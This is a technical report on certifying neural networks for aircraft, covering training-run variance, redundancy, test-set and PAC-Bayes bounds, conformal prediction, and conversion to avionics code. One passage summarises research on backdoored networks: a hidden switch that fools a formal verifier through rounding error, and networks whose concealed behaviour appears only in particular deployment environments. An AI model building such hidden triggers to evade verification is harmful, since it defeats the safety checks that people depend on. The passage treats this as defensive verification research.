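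Repeated training may be impractical for large models. MLEAP estimated that one training run of its larger speech model would take 2,000 days on ordinary processors, so 59 runs would take 323 years of computing. Graphics processors make such experiments more feasible, and *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 pre-training runs of language models with different initial weights and data orders. A team could also repeat only the fine-tuning, as D'Amour and colleagues did for several models, but it would learn nothing about variation in the pretrained layers.

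### Narrowing the spread

Changing the training method can sometimes reduce large differences between runs. *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?* (2026) gives an example with small networks that form a picture by updating the cells of a grid. Three of ten runs passed a quality check with synchronous training, in which the cells update together, and all ten passed it with asynchronous training.

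Data augmentation also reduces the variance between runs. Jordan found that removing augmentation lowered average accuracy about as much as removing 80% of the training data, but produced 3.5 times as much variance. Too high a learning rate increases the variance. Doubling the rate from its best value raised the standard deviation of test-set accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 percentage points, but Jordan estimates that the real variance between models grew fivefold.

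Developers can also average the outputs of several models, but the aircraft would then have to run all of them. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, disagreement fell from 10.7% for single models to 4.1% for averages of five and 2.0% for averages of 20. Averaging five snapshots from a single training run reduced disagreement to 6.1% without extra training, but the aircraft would still have to run all five.

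### Why assess models that will not fly

Only one frozen model is used in flight, so an applicant could argue that the other 58 are irrelevant. This argument has some merit, because if a team trains one model and tests it on enough new, representative data, the measured error rate is valid however unstable the learning algorithm is. LM-12 and LM-13 also involve examining the frozen model directly.

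Teams train many models and keep the best, which can overfit the test set. With the runway detector above, the best of 20 equally good models would on average appear about 0.4 points better than the rest, and the advantage would disappear on new images. *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026) reports a selection effect in a physics problem, where one configuration's error was lower in the original search than in any of ten later retrainings.

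Some developers select seeds deliberately. *An algorithmic framework for the optimization of deep neural networks architectures* (2023) treats the seed as one more setting to tune. On two forecasting tasks, none of 80 other seeds beat the chosen one, and their errors reached twice the best result on one task and five times on the other. With differences that large, choosing a seed may bring a real benefit, but only new data can confirm it. The same applies to certified robustness. In the 2026 study of ten seeds, the correlation between seeds' results on two sets of test data was 96.3% in one case and 45.5% in another, compared with 3.1% for accuracy in Jordan's work. An applicant can guard against overfitting by testing the chosen model once on untouched data, so this reply supports an independent test set more than it supports LM-11.

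Differences between training runs matter when a model has to be retrained. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, expect developers to replace a frozen model with a newly trained one when data from service make a change necessary. The new model needs its own tests however much the earlier runs differed. But if only 60% of those runs met the criteria, the developer knows in advance that an update may fail, and an authority has little reason to accept evidence from the old model in support of the new one.

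Repeated training is most useful for finding conditions in which the training data do not determine the model's output. A team can run ten models on 100,000 unlabelled frames from landing approaches and pick out those on which two models place a runway corner more than three pixels apart. If many of these frames show wet runways at dusk, the team can collect more data and test the frozen model more heavily in those conditions. A stress test of the frozen model alone would find this weakness only if someone had thought to test for it.

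Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the runs may have learned the same mistake. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Retraining on the same images would probably reproduce that fault with every seed. Meeting LM-11 is therefore useful mainly for finding weaknesses and preparing for retraining.

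### Redundant models

If training with different random seeds produces models that make different errors, an aircraft could carry two of them and reject any image on which they disagree. If their failures were independent, two models that each fail on one image in 1,000 would both fail on one in a million.

Separately trained models do not fail independently, because some images are difficult for all of them. If a share $\varepsilon_i$ of runs fails on image $i$, two runs both fail on it with probability $\varepsilon_i^2$. Averaged over all images, the rate of joint failure is

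$$\overline{\varepsilon^2} = \bar\varepsilon^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

The first term is the rate for independent failures, and the second depends on how much the difficulty varies between images. Suppose 0.1% of runs fail on each of 99% of the images, and 90% of runs fail on each of the remaining 1%. One model then fails on 1% of images and two fail together on 0.81%, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent. A majority vote among three models fails on 0.97%, so adding the second and third models barely reduces the failure rate.

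Jordan's finding that one model's errors on different images are roughly independent does not contradict this, because redundancy depends on different models' errors on the same image.

Published experiments give rough limits on how often two models fail together. Summers and Dinneen's models each had an error rate of about 10.0% and disagreed on 10.7% of images. Two models disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so exactly one is wrong on at most 10.7% of images. Both must therefore be wrong on at least 10.0 − 10.7/2 = 4.65% of images, compared with 1% if their failures were independent.

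Comparing outputs would catch cases where the two models give different wrong answers, but not cases where they give the same one. The ResNet-50 models of D'Amour and colleagues were wrong on 24.1% of ordinary photographs and disagreed on 16.0%, so on average two of them gave the same wrong answer on at least 8.1%. Some of these may be label errors rather than model errors, but an applicant could not assume so without checking the images.

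Retraining with another seed therefore offers limited protection. Different training data or network designs may make two models' failures less alike, but the applicant would have to measure this in each condition of the ODD. Two camera-based models will still fail together if fog hides the runway. The fog would not affect a second source of position that does not use the camera, such as satellite navigation.

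## Bounding the failure rate from test data

Repeated training shows how much the models from one learning algorithm differ, but a safety assessment also needs the failure rate of the model that flies. LM-04 requires a numerical limit on the gap between the model's training error and its expected error in operation, and LM-14 requires the applicant to check that limit on the test data.

Assessors don't ask for a failure rate for conventional software. EASA explains that they assign probabilities to hardware failures and rely on the development process to keep software errors rare enough. If the safety assessment of a learned function has to be quantitative, EASA wants performance figures that give a conservative estimate of each failure mode's probability.

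### Stating a bound and checking it

An applicant can derive a bound on the failure rate from the training process, using the amount of training data and a measure of how flexible the model is, as in the stability bounds for kernel methods. The applicant can also freeze the model and measure its errors on fresh examples, which gives a bound that doesn't depend on how the model was made. EASA accepts both approaches.

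With the first approach, LM-14 is a meaningful test only if the bound is tight. Suppose the runway network's training error is 1% and the applicant declares a gap of at most one percentage point, which implies an error rate of at most 2% on new images. If the network fails on 2.6% of 10,000 independent test images, the declared bound is almost certainly wrong, because chance would rarely shift the result by more than about 0.3 points. If the applicant had declared a gap of up to 30 points, almost any result would have been consistent with it.

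With the second approach, the check is circular if the applicant uses the same test set to derive the bound and to confirm it. Deriving the bound from one held-out set and checking it on another avoids this but requires more data.

### The bound from a fresh test set

Let $E$ be the model's true error rate and $\hat E$ its error rate on $n$ independent test examples from the same source. Hoeffding's inequality states that

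$$P\big(E \ge \hat E + t\big) \le e^{-2nt^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and $t$ to 0.01 gives $n = \ln 20/(2 \times 0.01^2)$, or about 15,000 images. The formula doesn't include the number of weights, so 15,000 images are enough for a network of any size.

Hoeffding's inequality assumes the results vary as much as possible, so its bound is looser than necessary when errors are rare. If the network fails on 150 of 15,000 images (1%), the inequality gives an upper bound of 2.0% on the true failure rate with 95% confidence. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives a bound of about 1.15%.

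The calculation is simpler if the network makes no errors in testing. A network with error rate $p$ passes all $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$. The table compares the required numbers of tests with the limits per flight hour that assessors use for large aeroplanes.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tests needed | Duration if each test is one flight hour | Severity with this limit per hour |
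|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | – |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | Major |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | Hazardous |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | Catastrophic |

These figures assume that the team fixed the model before it saw the test results. Cima and colleagues warn that testing several models on one test set can invalidate the guarantee unless the developer controls this carefully. If the team fixes 20 models in advance and wants a bound that holds for whichever one it picks, it has to divide the 5% risk by 20. The Hoeffding bound then requires about 30,000 images instead of 15,000. This correction doesn't work if the team keeps adjusting the model in response to the test results, because it can no longer count the models in advance.

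### Why frames are not independent tests

As with the stability bounds, similar frames from one approach don't count as independent examples. For groups of $m$ frames whose errors have correlation ρ, a set of $n$ frames is worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones when estimating the average error. With 300,000 frames from 500 landings and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 1,000 frames. Even with a correlation of 0.05, it is fewer than 10,000. If the applicant treats each landing as one test and all 500 are free of failures, it can claim a failure rate below 0.6% per landing with 95% confidence, but not a rate of one in 100,000 per frame.

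The same problem affects how the data are split. EASA requires that the test set share no data points with the training and validation sets. Two neighbouring frames are different data points, so a random split of the frames meets this requirement as worded but still puts near-copies of training images in the test set. The developer should therefore keep all frames from the same landing in one set, and preferably all frames from the same airport.

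### VC bounds

A bound that needs only the training data would be valuable because fresh flight data are expensive. The oldest such bounds come from Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), who related generalisation to the complexity of the whole family of models the learning algorithm can choose from.

The VC dimension $d$ is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For example, a straight line can separate three points in a plane (not all on one line) into any two groups, but it can't do this for any set of four points, so $d$ is 3. In the form that EASA gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

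$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

With 95% confidence, this gives:

| VC dimension | Bound on the gap with 100,000 training examples | Examples needed for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.019 | 405,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 124 million |
| 1 million | No information | 124 billion |

A ReLU network's VC dimension can exceed its number of weights, so the last row is realistic for a small image network. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every model in the family and every source of data, including one that labels images at random.

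### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") depend on how far training moved the model from a starting assumption, rather than on everything the family could represent. Before training, the developer chooses a prior $P$, which is a probability distribution over the possible weights. After training, the developer chooses a second distribution $Q$, usually concentrated around the trained weights. With probability at least 1 − δ,

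$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat E_Q \,\|\, E_Q\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $\hat E_Q$ and $E_Q$ are the average training error and average true error of networks drawn at random from $Q$. KL measures how much $Q$ differs from $P$, and kl applies the same measure to two error rates: $\mathrm{kl}(a\|b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$.

Suppose $n$ is 100,000, the average training error is 2% and the KL term is 5,000. The right-hand side is then 0.050, and the largest true error that satisfies the inequality is 9.9%. This bound is informative, unlike the VC bound for a large network, but a fresh test set gives a much tighter bound. If the network fails on 2% of 15,000 independent test images, the exact binomial upper limit on its true error is about 2.2%.

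The developer can reduce the KL term by training a first network on part of the data, centring the prior on its weights and calculating the bound on the rest. The bound is tighter when the weights move less in the second stage of training. If they don't move at all, the KL term is zero and the remaining data serve as an ordinary test set. Part of the improvement therefore comes from holding data back, which the developer hoped to avoid.

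Another difficulty for airborne use is that the bound limits the average error of networks drawn at random from $Q$, but the aircraft carries a single frozen network, whose error could be higher than that average.

Compression bounds do apply to a single network. If the developer can describe the trained network in $b$ bits, using a code chosen before seeing the training data, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

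$$G \le \sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 100,000 training examples, the network would have to fit into about 2,900 bits, or 360 bytes, to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 at 95% confidence. A million weights at one byte each take up 8 million bits and would require about 277 million examples. EASA mentions compression as a way to obtain stronger bounds and doesn't exclude the use of such bounds in the foreseeable future. For a camera network, however, the test-set bound is currently the practical choice.

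### From errors per image to failures per hour

Safety requirements limit system failures per flight hour, whereas a test set measures errors per image. At ten images per second, the runway network processes 36,000 images an hour. If every error caused a system failure, a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours would allow an error rate of only 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per image.

In practice, other software filters the network's output. Suppose the network misplaces the runway on 1% of frames, and the filter passes on a wrong position only after five wrong frames in a row. If the errors are independent, the system fails about 3.6 times in a million hours, which is within the limit for a major failure.

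Suppose instead that errors come in bursts, so that after one wrong frame the next is wrong with probability 0.9. The network still fails on 1% of frames, but about 36 bursts begin every hour and 66% of them last for at least five frames, so the system fails about 24 times an hour. A test set of unrelated images can't distinguish this network from the previous one, although the system fails more than six million times as often with this one. The applicant therefore has to test the network and the filter together on complete approaches.

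Assessors average the probability of a failure over the whole flight, even when the system is in use for only part of it. With an average flight of two hours and one landing per flight, a limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour allows a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per landing. To show this directly with 95% confidence, the applicant would need about 150,000 landings without a failure.

EASA outlines one possible method for the conversion. The applicant first lists the ways the learned component can fail and chooses error measures that reflect the hazard. For the runway network, one measure could be the share of approaches on which the calculated distance is more than 10% too large. The applicant then converts the measured error into a failure probability, adds a margin for the generalisation gap and works out how the filter changes the result. EASA acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning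 to safety analysis is difficult and needs further research.

EASA also cautions that these errors are averages, which can hide frequent failures in rare conditions. Under its method, the applicant therefore looks for regions of the ODD where errors are concentrated, then restricts the system's use there or changes its design.

Bounding the error rate separately for each condition requires more data. With five ODD parameters of four grades each, every pair of parameters has 16 combinations of grades. Ruling out an error rate of one in 1,000 for each combination with 95% confidence takes at least 16 × 3,000 = 48,000 independent images without an error, spread evenly over the combinations. The 95% confidence applies to each combination separately, not to all of them together.

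### The limit on showing ultra-reliability

Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing can't show that the most critical software meets its required failure rate. A test fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying around the clock would need 342 years to accumulate 3 billion hours. If the software failed and the developer corrected the fault, the corrected software would, strictly speaking, need a new test.

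Redundancy would make the testing feasible if the channels were known to fail independently. Two such channels that each fail once in about 32,000 hours would fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours, and testing each channel would take about 95,000 hours. Butler and Finelli object that testing can't establish independence at this level, because joint failures are too rare to observe. Evidence on retrained networks strengthens this objection, because their errors coincide far more often than independence would predict. EASA asks applicants who duplicate a function to check that the errors of the two items are uncorrelated.

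Adding a monitor that rejects the network's wrong outputs leads to a similar problem. Suppose the landing system is allowed to fail on 2 × 10⁻⁵ of landings and a monitor catches 99% of the network's failures. The network is then allowed to fail once in 500 landings, and ruling out a higher rate takes only about 1,500 failure-free landings. But the applicant also has to demonstrate that the monitor catches 99% of failures, which takes 299 network failures, all of them caught. At one failure per 500 landings, observing them takes about 150,000 landings, as many as testing the whole system directly. The applicant can save time only by producing failures artificially, for example in a simulator, and must then justify the assumption that the monitor will catch real failures equally well.

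The limits on testing apply to all software, but conventional software is approved on evidence other than a measured failure rate. Neural networks lack some of that evidence, so the limits affect them more. This supports EASA's decision to initially exclude learned components that contain items at DAL A or B. For a major failure, the 300,000 hours of testing required is a lot but feasible.

The limit doesn't apply when a developer can check every possible input, as with collision-avoidance networks on a fixed grid. It also matters less for surrogate models, which imitate a slower but trusted calculation. EASA lets developers test these entirely on data from the original calculation, so the number of tests is limited mainly by computing time. For other models, EASA wants real test data wherever possible, with synthetic data added where appropriate, such as at the edge of the flight envelope.

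Airlines can accumulate flight hours much faster than a test programme. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year reach 300,000 hours in about five weeks and 30 million in ten years. A developer could install the runway network on such a fleet without connecting it to the controls, and compare its outputs with satellite positions. This would sample many real approaches before any pilot relied on the system. However, satellite positions are not accurate enough to check every corner to a fraction of a pixel.

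### Whether the test set represents operation

All test-set calculations assume that the test examples come from the same distribution as the inputs in service. This assumption must be as accurate as the claim that depends on it. If one landing in 1,000 takes place in conditions that the test set leaves out, the network could fail on every such landing and still pass any number of tests. The true failure rate could then be 1 in 1,000 even if the test data appear to support 1 in 100,000.

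The MLEAP Consortium studied how to assess whether a data set is complete and representative. It identified more than 15 factors that affect these properties and tested the most relevant methods on small data sets, then on larger ones and finally on its aviation cases. The consortium found the results encouraging overall, but no method could isolate even a few of the factors, and every method needed an expert to interpret its results. Tests on numerical representations of speech produced nothing useful. An applicant can therefore find obvious gaps in the data, but can't yet reliably measure how representative the data are. For claims of very low failure rates, this may be a more serious weakness than having too few examples.

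The consortium updated EASA's classification of the known generalisation bounds and found common mistakes in how developers build and evaluate models. These include unsuitable training objectives, poor data splits, models of the wrong complexity and inappropriate performance measures. Such mistakes can make a correct formula give a misleading result. For example, a tight bound on average precision doesn't limit how often the estimated distance to the runway is wrong by more than 10%.

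### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to each output, rather than giving one failure rate for the whole model. The developer chooses a coverage rate, such as 90%, and the method returns a set of possible answers that contains the true one at least that often on average. It works with any trained model but needs a calibration set of $n$ examples not used in training.

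For each calibration image, the developer calculates a score that measures how wrong the model was, such as the largest error among the four runway corners. The developer sorts the scores and takes the one at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where 1 − α is the coverage rate and the brackets mean rounding up. In flight, the system draws a circle around each predicted corner, with that score as its radius.

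Suppose the developer has calibration images from 19 separate landings. Their scores run from 0.2 to 1.7 pixels in steps of 0.1, followed by 2.0, 2.6 and 4.1. For 90% coverage, $k$ is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the radius is the 18th lowest score, 2.6 pixels. If the new landing comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It is therefore among the lowest 18, and so at most 2.6 pixels, with probability 18/20.

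This radius is acceptable at 300 metres from the runway, where the landing system tolerates an error of three pixels per corner. At 3,000 metres the tolerance is 0.3 pixels, so the system should reject the output. The developer could also divide each error by the runway's apparent width before ranking the scores, which would make the circles smaller for distant runways.

Guaranteeing high coverage requires as much data as demonstrating a low failure rate. For 99% coverage with 19 calibration images, $k$ would be 20, but there are only 19 scores, so the method can't give a finite radius. It needs at least 99 images for 99% coverage and 99,999 for 99.999%.

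The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. With 19 images, about one set in 20 gives a true coverage below 77% instead of the intended 90%. With 999 images, about one set in 20 gives a true coverage below about 88%. Coverage can also vary between conditions. If 10% of landings take place at dusk, coverage of 95% by day and 45% at dusk still averages 90%. Calibrating separately for dusk would correct this if the developer has data from enough dusk landings.

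### When conditions change

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have appeared in any order. Independent examples from one source are exchangeable, but successive frames from the same landing approach are not. The developer should therefore use one frame per approach, or score each approach by its worst frame, which gives a guarantee for the whole approach.

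A change in conditions breaks the assumption. If haze doubles every error in the example, the 2.6-pixel circles contain only the corners whose errors would be at most 1.3 pixels in clear air. Errors were that small in 12 of the 19 calibration landings, so coverage falls to roughly 63%. The circles stay the same size, and nothing in the output indicates that the guarantee no longer holds.

If the developer knows how conditions have changed, they can restore the coverage by giving more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new conditions. Other methods widen the prediction set after each miss, but they need the true answer soon after each prediction. They would also change the system's behaviour in service, which is hard to reconcile with EASA's exclusion of online learning.

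A detector for unfamiliar inputs can catch some of these changes. Cima and colleagues consider it essential to check that inputs fit the right distribution before guaranteeing performance on unseen data. Slower changes, such as a lens that gradually wears, may show up only in records from many flights. EASA expects the applicant to decide before entry into service which data to record, and to set thresholds and evaluation periods for checking that the design assumptions still hold. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) also suggests that other aviation authorities ask how applicants will detect and manage data drift after deployment.

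## Keeping guarantees when the model moves to the aircraft computer

Engineers convert the trained model into an executable inference model that runs on the aircraft, and the two models can give different outputs for the same image. A proof or test result for the trained model therefore applies in flight only if the conversion preserved the relevant property. To meet IMP-06, the applicant has to show that it did.

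### From weights to machine code

De Albuquerque (2023), in *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems*, outlines a path that runs from training and optimisation to an embedded function on the target hardware. Each step along the way can change the output:

| Step | What happens | What can change the output |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Engineers fix the weights and switch off functions used only in training | A layer left in training mode may still drop neurons at random |
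| Export | A program writes the network to an exchange format | Two tools may interpret the same layer differently |
| Optimisation | A program merges layers or removes weights | Merging changes the rounding, and removing weights changes the function |
| Lower precision | Shorter numbers replace 32-bit ones | Weights and intermediate results become coarser |
| Code generation | A program or a programmer writes source code | The code may contain errors or add numbers in a different order |
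| Compilation | A compiler produces machine code | A combined multiply-and-add rounds once instead of twice |
| Target hardware | The processor runs the machine code | Processors differ in how they split up sums and treat very small numbers |

Exporting a model can introduce a mismatch large enough to matter. Two common conventions for doubling the size of an image place its contents half a pixel apart. If the runway network was trained with one convention and runs with the other, the runway corners it predicts will probably shift by about half a pixel, which is more than the 0.3-pixel tolerance at 3,000 metres.

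ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is the most widely used exchange format. The ONNX project (ONNX, 2026) provides its model checker only on a best-effort basis, and a draft of the project's security assurance case leaves out the separate programs that execute the models. An applicant therefore has to check the meaning of each layer by other means.

The team also has to decide where DO-178C takes over. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, propose giving the frozen network to the software team as low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from directly. They advise against loading the weights as a separate data file, because DO-178C would then require the team to verify all the behaviour resulting from the file. They consider this impossible for a large network. Their argument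 covers only DAL D, where the standard's objectives for low-level requirements don't apply. At higher levels, the team would have to show that its tests cover requirements that nobody can interpret.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Because of rounding, the order of addition can change the result in flight as well as in training. In 32-bit single precision, (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1, but 10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) gives 0.

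If this sum were a classifier's score for "runway" and the score for "taxiway" were 0.5, the classifier would answer "runway" with the first order of addition and "taxiway" with the second. Ordinary networks rarely contain such large opposing numbers, but a much smaller error can change the answer when the two scores are nearly equal. Single-precision numbers near 10 are about 0.000001 apart, so if both scores are near 10 and "runway" is higher by one such step, a different order of addition can reverse the decision.

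For a sum of $n$ products of weights $w_i$ and inputs $x_i$, the rounding error is at most

$$\frac{nu}{1-nu}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i x_i|$$

Here $u$ is the largest relative error of one operation, and the formula ignores results too small for the format. With 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 100, the limit is 0.006 in single precision ($u = 2^{-24}$). In 16-bit half precision ($u = 2^{-11}$) it is 95, while the sum can be at most 100. A guarantee has to use the limit, even though typical errors are far smaller.

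### Smaller numbers

Quantisation replaces 32-bit numbers with shorter ones, often 8-bit integers, which need only a quarter of the memory. If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, the converter can multiply each by 127 and store the nearest whole number. A weight of 0.4237 becomes 54, which stands for 54/127, or about 0.4252.

Each weight changes by at most 0.004, but the changes can add up. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, its sum could change by up to 3.9. If the changes to the weights are unrelated, the sum typically changes by about 0.07.

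Quantisation can also cause errors that appear only in rare conditions. Developers usually set the range for intermediate results from sample images. If those results never exceed 6 in the samples but reach 9 on a wet runway at dusk, the inference model cuts them off at 6. Average accuracy would barely change, so the team should compare the original and quantised models separately in each condition of the ODD.

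Integer arithmetic helps with assurance because its sums are exact in any order, as long as the total does not overflow. A 32-bit accumulator can hold the sum of more than 130,000 products of two 8-bit numbers. So although quantisation weakens the link to the original proof, it makes the final model easier to describe exactly.

### Proofs that fail for deployed code

Most verifiers assume that the network calculates with exact real numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested this assumption on MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They looked for images that the running network classified differently, within the distance where MIPVerify had proven that the classification could not change. They tried 64 images on each of five CPU and GPU implementations of the network and succeeded in 82 of the 320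 cases. A fast convolution method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

Jia and Rinard had adjusted the brightness of each test image until the verifier could only just prove robustness. CROWN, which overestimates the range of outputs, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the adjusted ones. The overestimate left room for rounding errors in this test, but Jia and Rinard could still make CROWN give a wrong result with a network designed for the purpose.

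A malicious designer can cause much larger failures. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, hid a switch in a digit classifier so that a rounding error determined whether the verifier could detect it. The verifier, MIPVerify, reported that 4.38% of test images had a damaging input within the set distance, but the true figure was 100%. Other researchers have since designed networks whose hidden behaviour appears only in a particular deployment environment. Even a verifier that is sound for the theoretical network can accept them.

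Zombori and colleagues also found that making tiny random changes to the weights can defend against their attack. The smallest changes they tried did not affect accuracy. About half of the changes disabled the switch, and when it still worked, MIPVerify detected it for 76% to 98% of the test images. They expect other numerical attacks to be possible, so this defence is not a general solution.

For networks that nobody has tampered with, the risk seems much smaller. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined three image classifiers with a formally verified program that calculates certified radii in exact arithmetic. A search for nearby images that refute the certificates found them only at radii of about 0.000002 or less, and none at the usual radii of 0.14 to 0.3. After Murray altered the weights to amplify rounding errors, the search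 refuted between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates, while test accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

An applicant that trains its own network can therefore expect rounding to matter mainly near decision boundaries, while one that starts from someone else's weights has more reason to check for tampering. In both cases the original proof is incomplete because the program that produced it did not account for the size of the rounding errors.

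### Comparing the two versions

The simplest way to get evidence is to run both versions on the same images and check that their outputs agree within a stated tolerance. The images don't need labels, so the team can use flight recordings as well as the test set. If the corners differ by less than the tolerance on all of 3,000 independent images, the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one image in 1,000 would exceed it. The team can also use a gradient search to look for the image on which the two versions differ most.

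As with repeated training runs, the team should compare scores or positions rather than final decisions. Even close agreement applies only to the images tested, so it cannot by itself show that a proof covering every input in a region still holds on the aircraft computer.

### Bounding the difference

A bound on the difference between the two networks can carry such a proof over. Let $e_k$ be the largest possible difference after layer $k$, $L_k$ the layer's Lipschitz constant and $r_k$ the new error that conversion adds there. Then

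$$e_k \le L_k\,e_{k-1} + r_k$$

Suppose each of ten layers adds an error of at most 0.002. The final difference is at most 0.02 if every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but this bound rises to about 2 if every constant is 2. Networks with a built-in limit on sensitivity are therefore also easier to convert with a guarantee.

A verifier can often find a tighter bound by analysing both networks together. For example, if the weight that changed from 0.4237 to 0.4252 has an input between 0 and 1, bounding the two products separately gives a difference of up to 0.4252, because this allows one network to receive 1 while the other receives 0. If the verifier subtracts one product from the other before bounding, the difference is at most 0.0015.

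The bound on conversion error reduces the margin that can be guaranteed. Suppose a verifier has proved that the "runway" score exceeds every other class's score by at least 0.30 throughout a region, and conversion changes each score by at most 0.05. The runway score may fall by 0.05 while another rises by 0.05, so the inference model keeps a margin of at least 0.20. If each score could change by 0.15, no margin would be guaranteed. Conversion error also adds to position error. If the corner error is proved to be at most 2.4 pixels and conversion adds at most 0.4, the total is at most 2.8 pixels, which is within a three-pixel limit.

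The deduction doubles if the aircraft calculates the certified radius itself, because both the measured margin and the margin at the disturbed input may be wrong. With a measured margin of 0.8, $L$ = 1 and an error of 0.05 per score, the deduction is 0.2, which leaves a margin of 0.6 and reduces the radius from 0.57 to 0.42.

Murray applies this kind of deduction to rounding errors. A Lipschitz constant can't account for them, because rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount, however close the inputs are. The method therefore keeps the real-number network's Lipschitz constant and separately bounds the rounding error over the whole region. The table gives the share of test examples certified, with single-precision networks in the last two columns.

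| Test data | Real arithmetic | Worst-case rounding | Rounding partly measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| HIGGS-1024 (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10. The character classifier has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 classifier, so network size does not explain the difference. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, while the ordinary deduction grows with the radius. The ratio of the two is about six times as high for CIFAR-10 as for the characters.

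The last column relies on an additional run in 64-bit arithmetic, which is easy on the ground but would add computation to every frame in flight. Rounding did not weaken the certificates in 64-bit arithmetic, but the method certified no examples in 16-bit arithmetic. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but not the program that implements it. The results cover only fully connected networks, so they don't show what the deduction would be for a convolutional runway network.

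### Verifying the final model

The team can also repeat the proof on the inference model. The verifier must then model the number format and the operations that the aircraft computer performs. Jia and Rinard discuss several remedies:

- **Conservative rounding:** the verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The result holds only for implementations that the verifier's error model covers.
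- **Exact solvers:** these remove rounding from the verifier, but they are probably too slow for large networks, and the result applies only if the network also calculates exactly.
- **Quantised arithmetic:** the network and the verifier use the same coarse steps, so small numerical errors cannot accumulate. Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied robust training and verification much less for these networks.

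Proving the property for a slightly larger radius is tempting but gives no guarantee, because the verifier's error could exceed the extra distance.

Ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways that may round differently. Zombori and colleagues therefore argue that a proof for a parallel implementation has to cover every order that could occur. Fixing the order of operations makes the computation simpler to model.

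For small networks with rounded inputs, it is much simpler to run the final program on every possible input, on the aircraft computer itself. The HorizontalCAS grid in the DLR's safety-net study has 2.15 million points, so this would take 36 minutes at one millisecond per point. The test would also cover errors from the compiler and the processor, without a mathematical model of how the computer rounds numbers.

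### Traceable conversion

A simple conversion is easier to check than a heavily optimised one. The program ACETONE generates C code for aircraft computers from a frozen network. According to ISAE-SUPAERO, a French aerospace engineering school, De Albuquerque's thesis on ACETONE aims to describe the inference model unambiguously, make the executable traceable to that description, keep timing predictable and use hardware efficiently. The thesis defines each type of layer as a mathematical function, so a reviewer can compare the generated code with a written definition. This makes the calculation traceable but doesn't explain what an individual weight does.

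ONERA's public code repository, *ACETONE*, includes a tool that compares the generated program's outputs with those of the training software. Its examples use 1,000 inputs each for a collision-avoidance network and an image classifier. The comparison provides evidence but does not bound the difference between the outputs. In mid-2026 the published package, ONERA's *acetone-nnet*, was at version 0.3.2, which suggests that the tool is still in development.

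Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, divide a network among several processor cores by assigning whole layers to each core. They leave the code within each layer unchanged, so the sums keep their order. For a network based on the image classifier GoogLeNet, they calculated a worst-case execution time of 29.0 billion cycles on one core and 26.8 billion on four. Using four cores cuts the time by only 8% because two early layers account for 83% of the work and must run one after the other. At a billion cycles per second, the four-core time is about 27 seconds, far too long for a landing camera. The calculation assumed a simpler processor than their test board, but it shows why they recommend this approach for small and medium-sized networks.

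A separate effort concerns the exchange format, ONNX. In *SONNX*, a talk at the DATE 2026 conference, Jenn described its limits for certification and the need for a safety-related profile, a restricted version with precise rules for what each operation means. The SONNX working group was presenting initial results at the time. Critical Software, a company in the group, reports that two papers on its formal methods for the profile were accepted for 2026 conferences, one on specifying and verifying individual operations. A finished profile would make errors such as the half-pixel shift easier to prevent, but the code generator would still have to follow it correctly.

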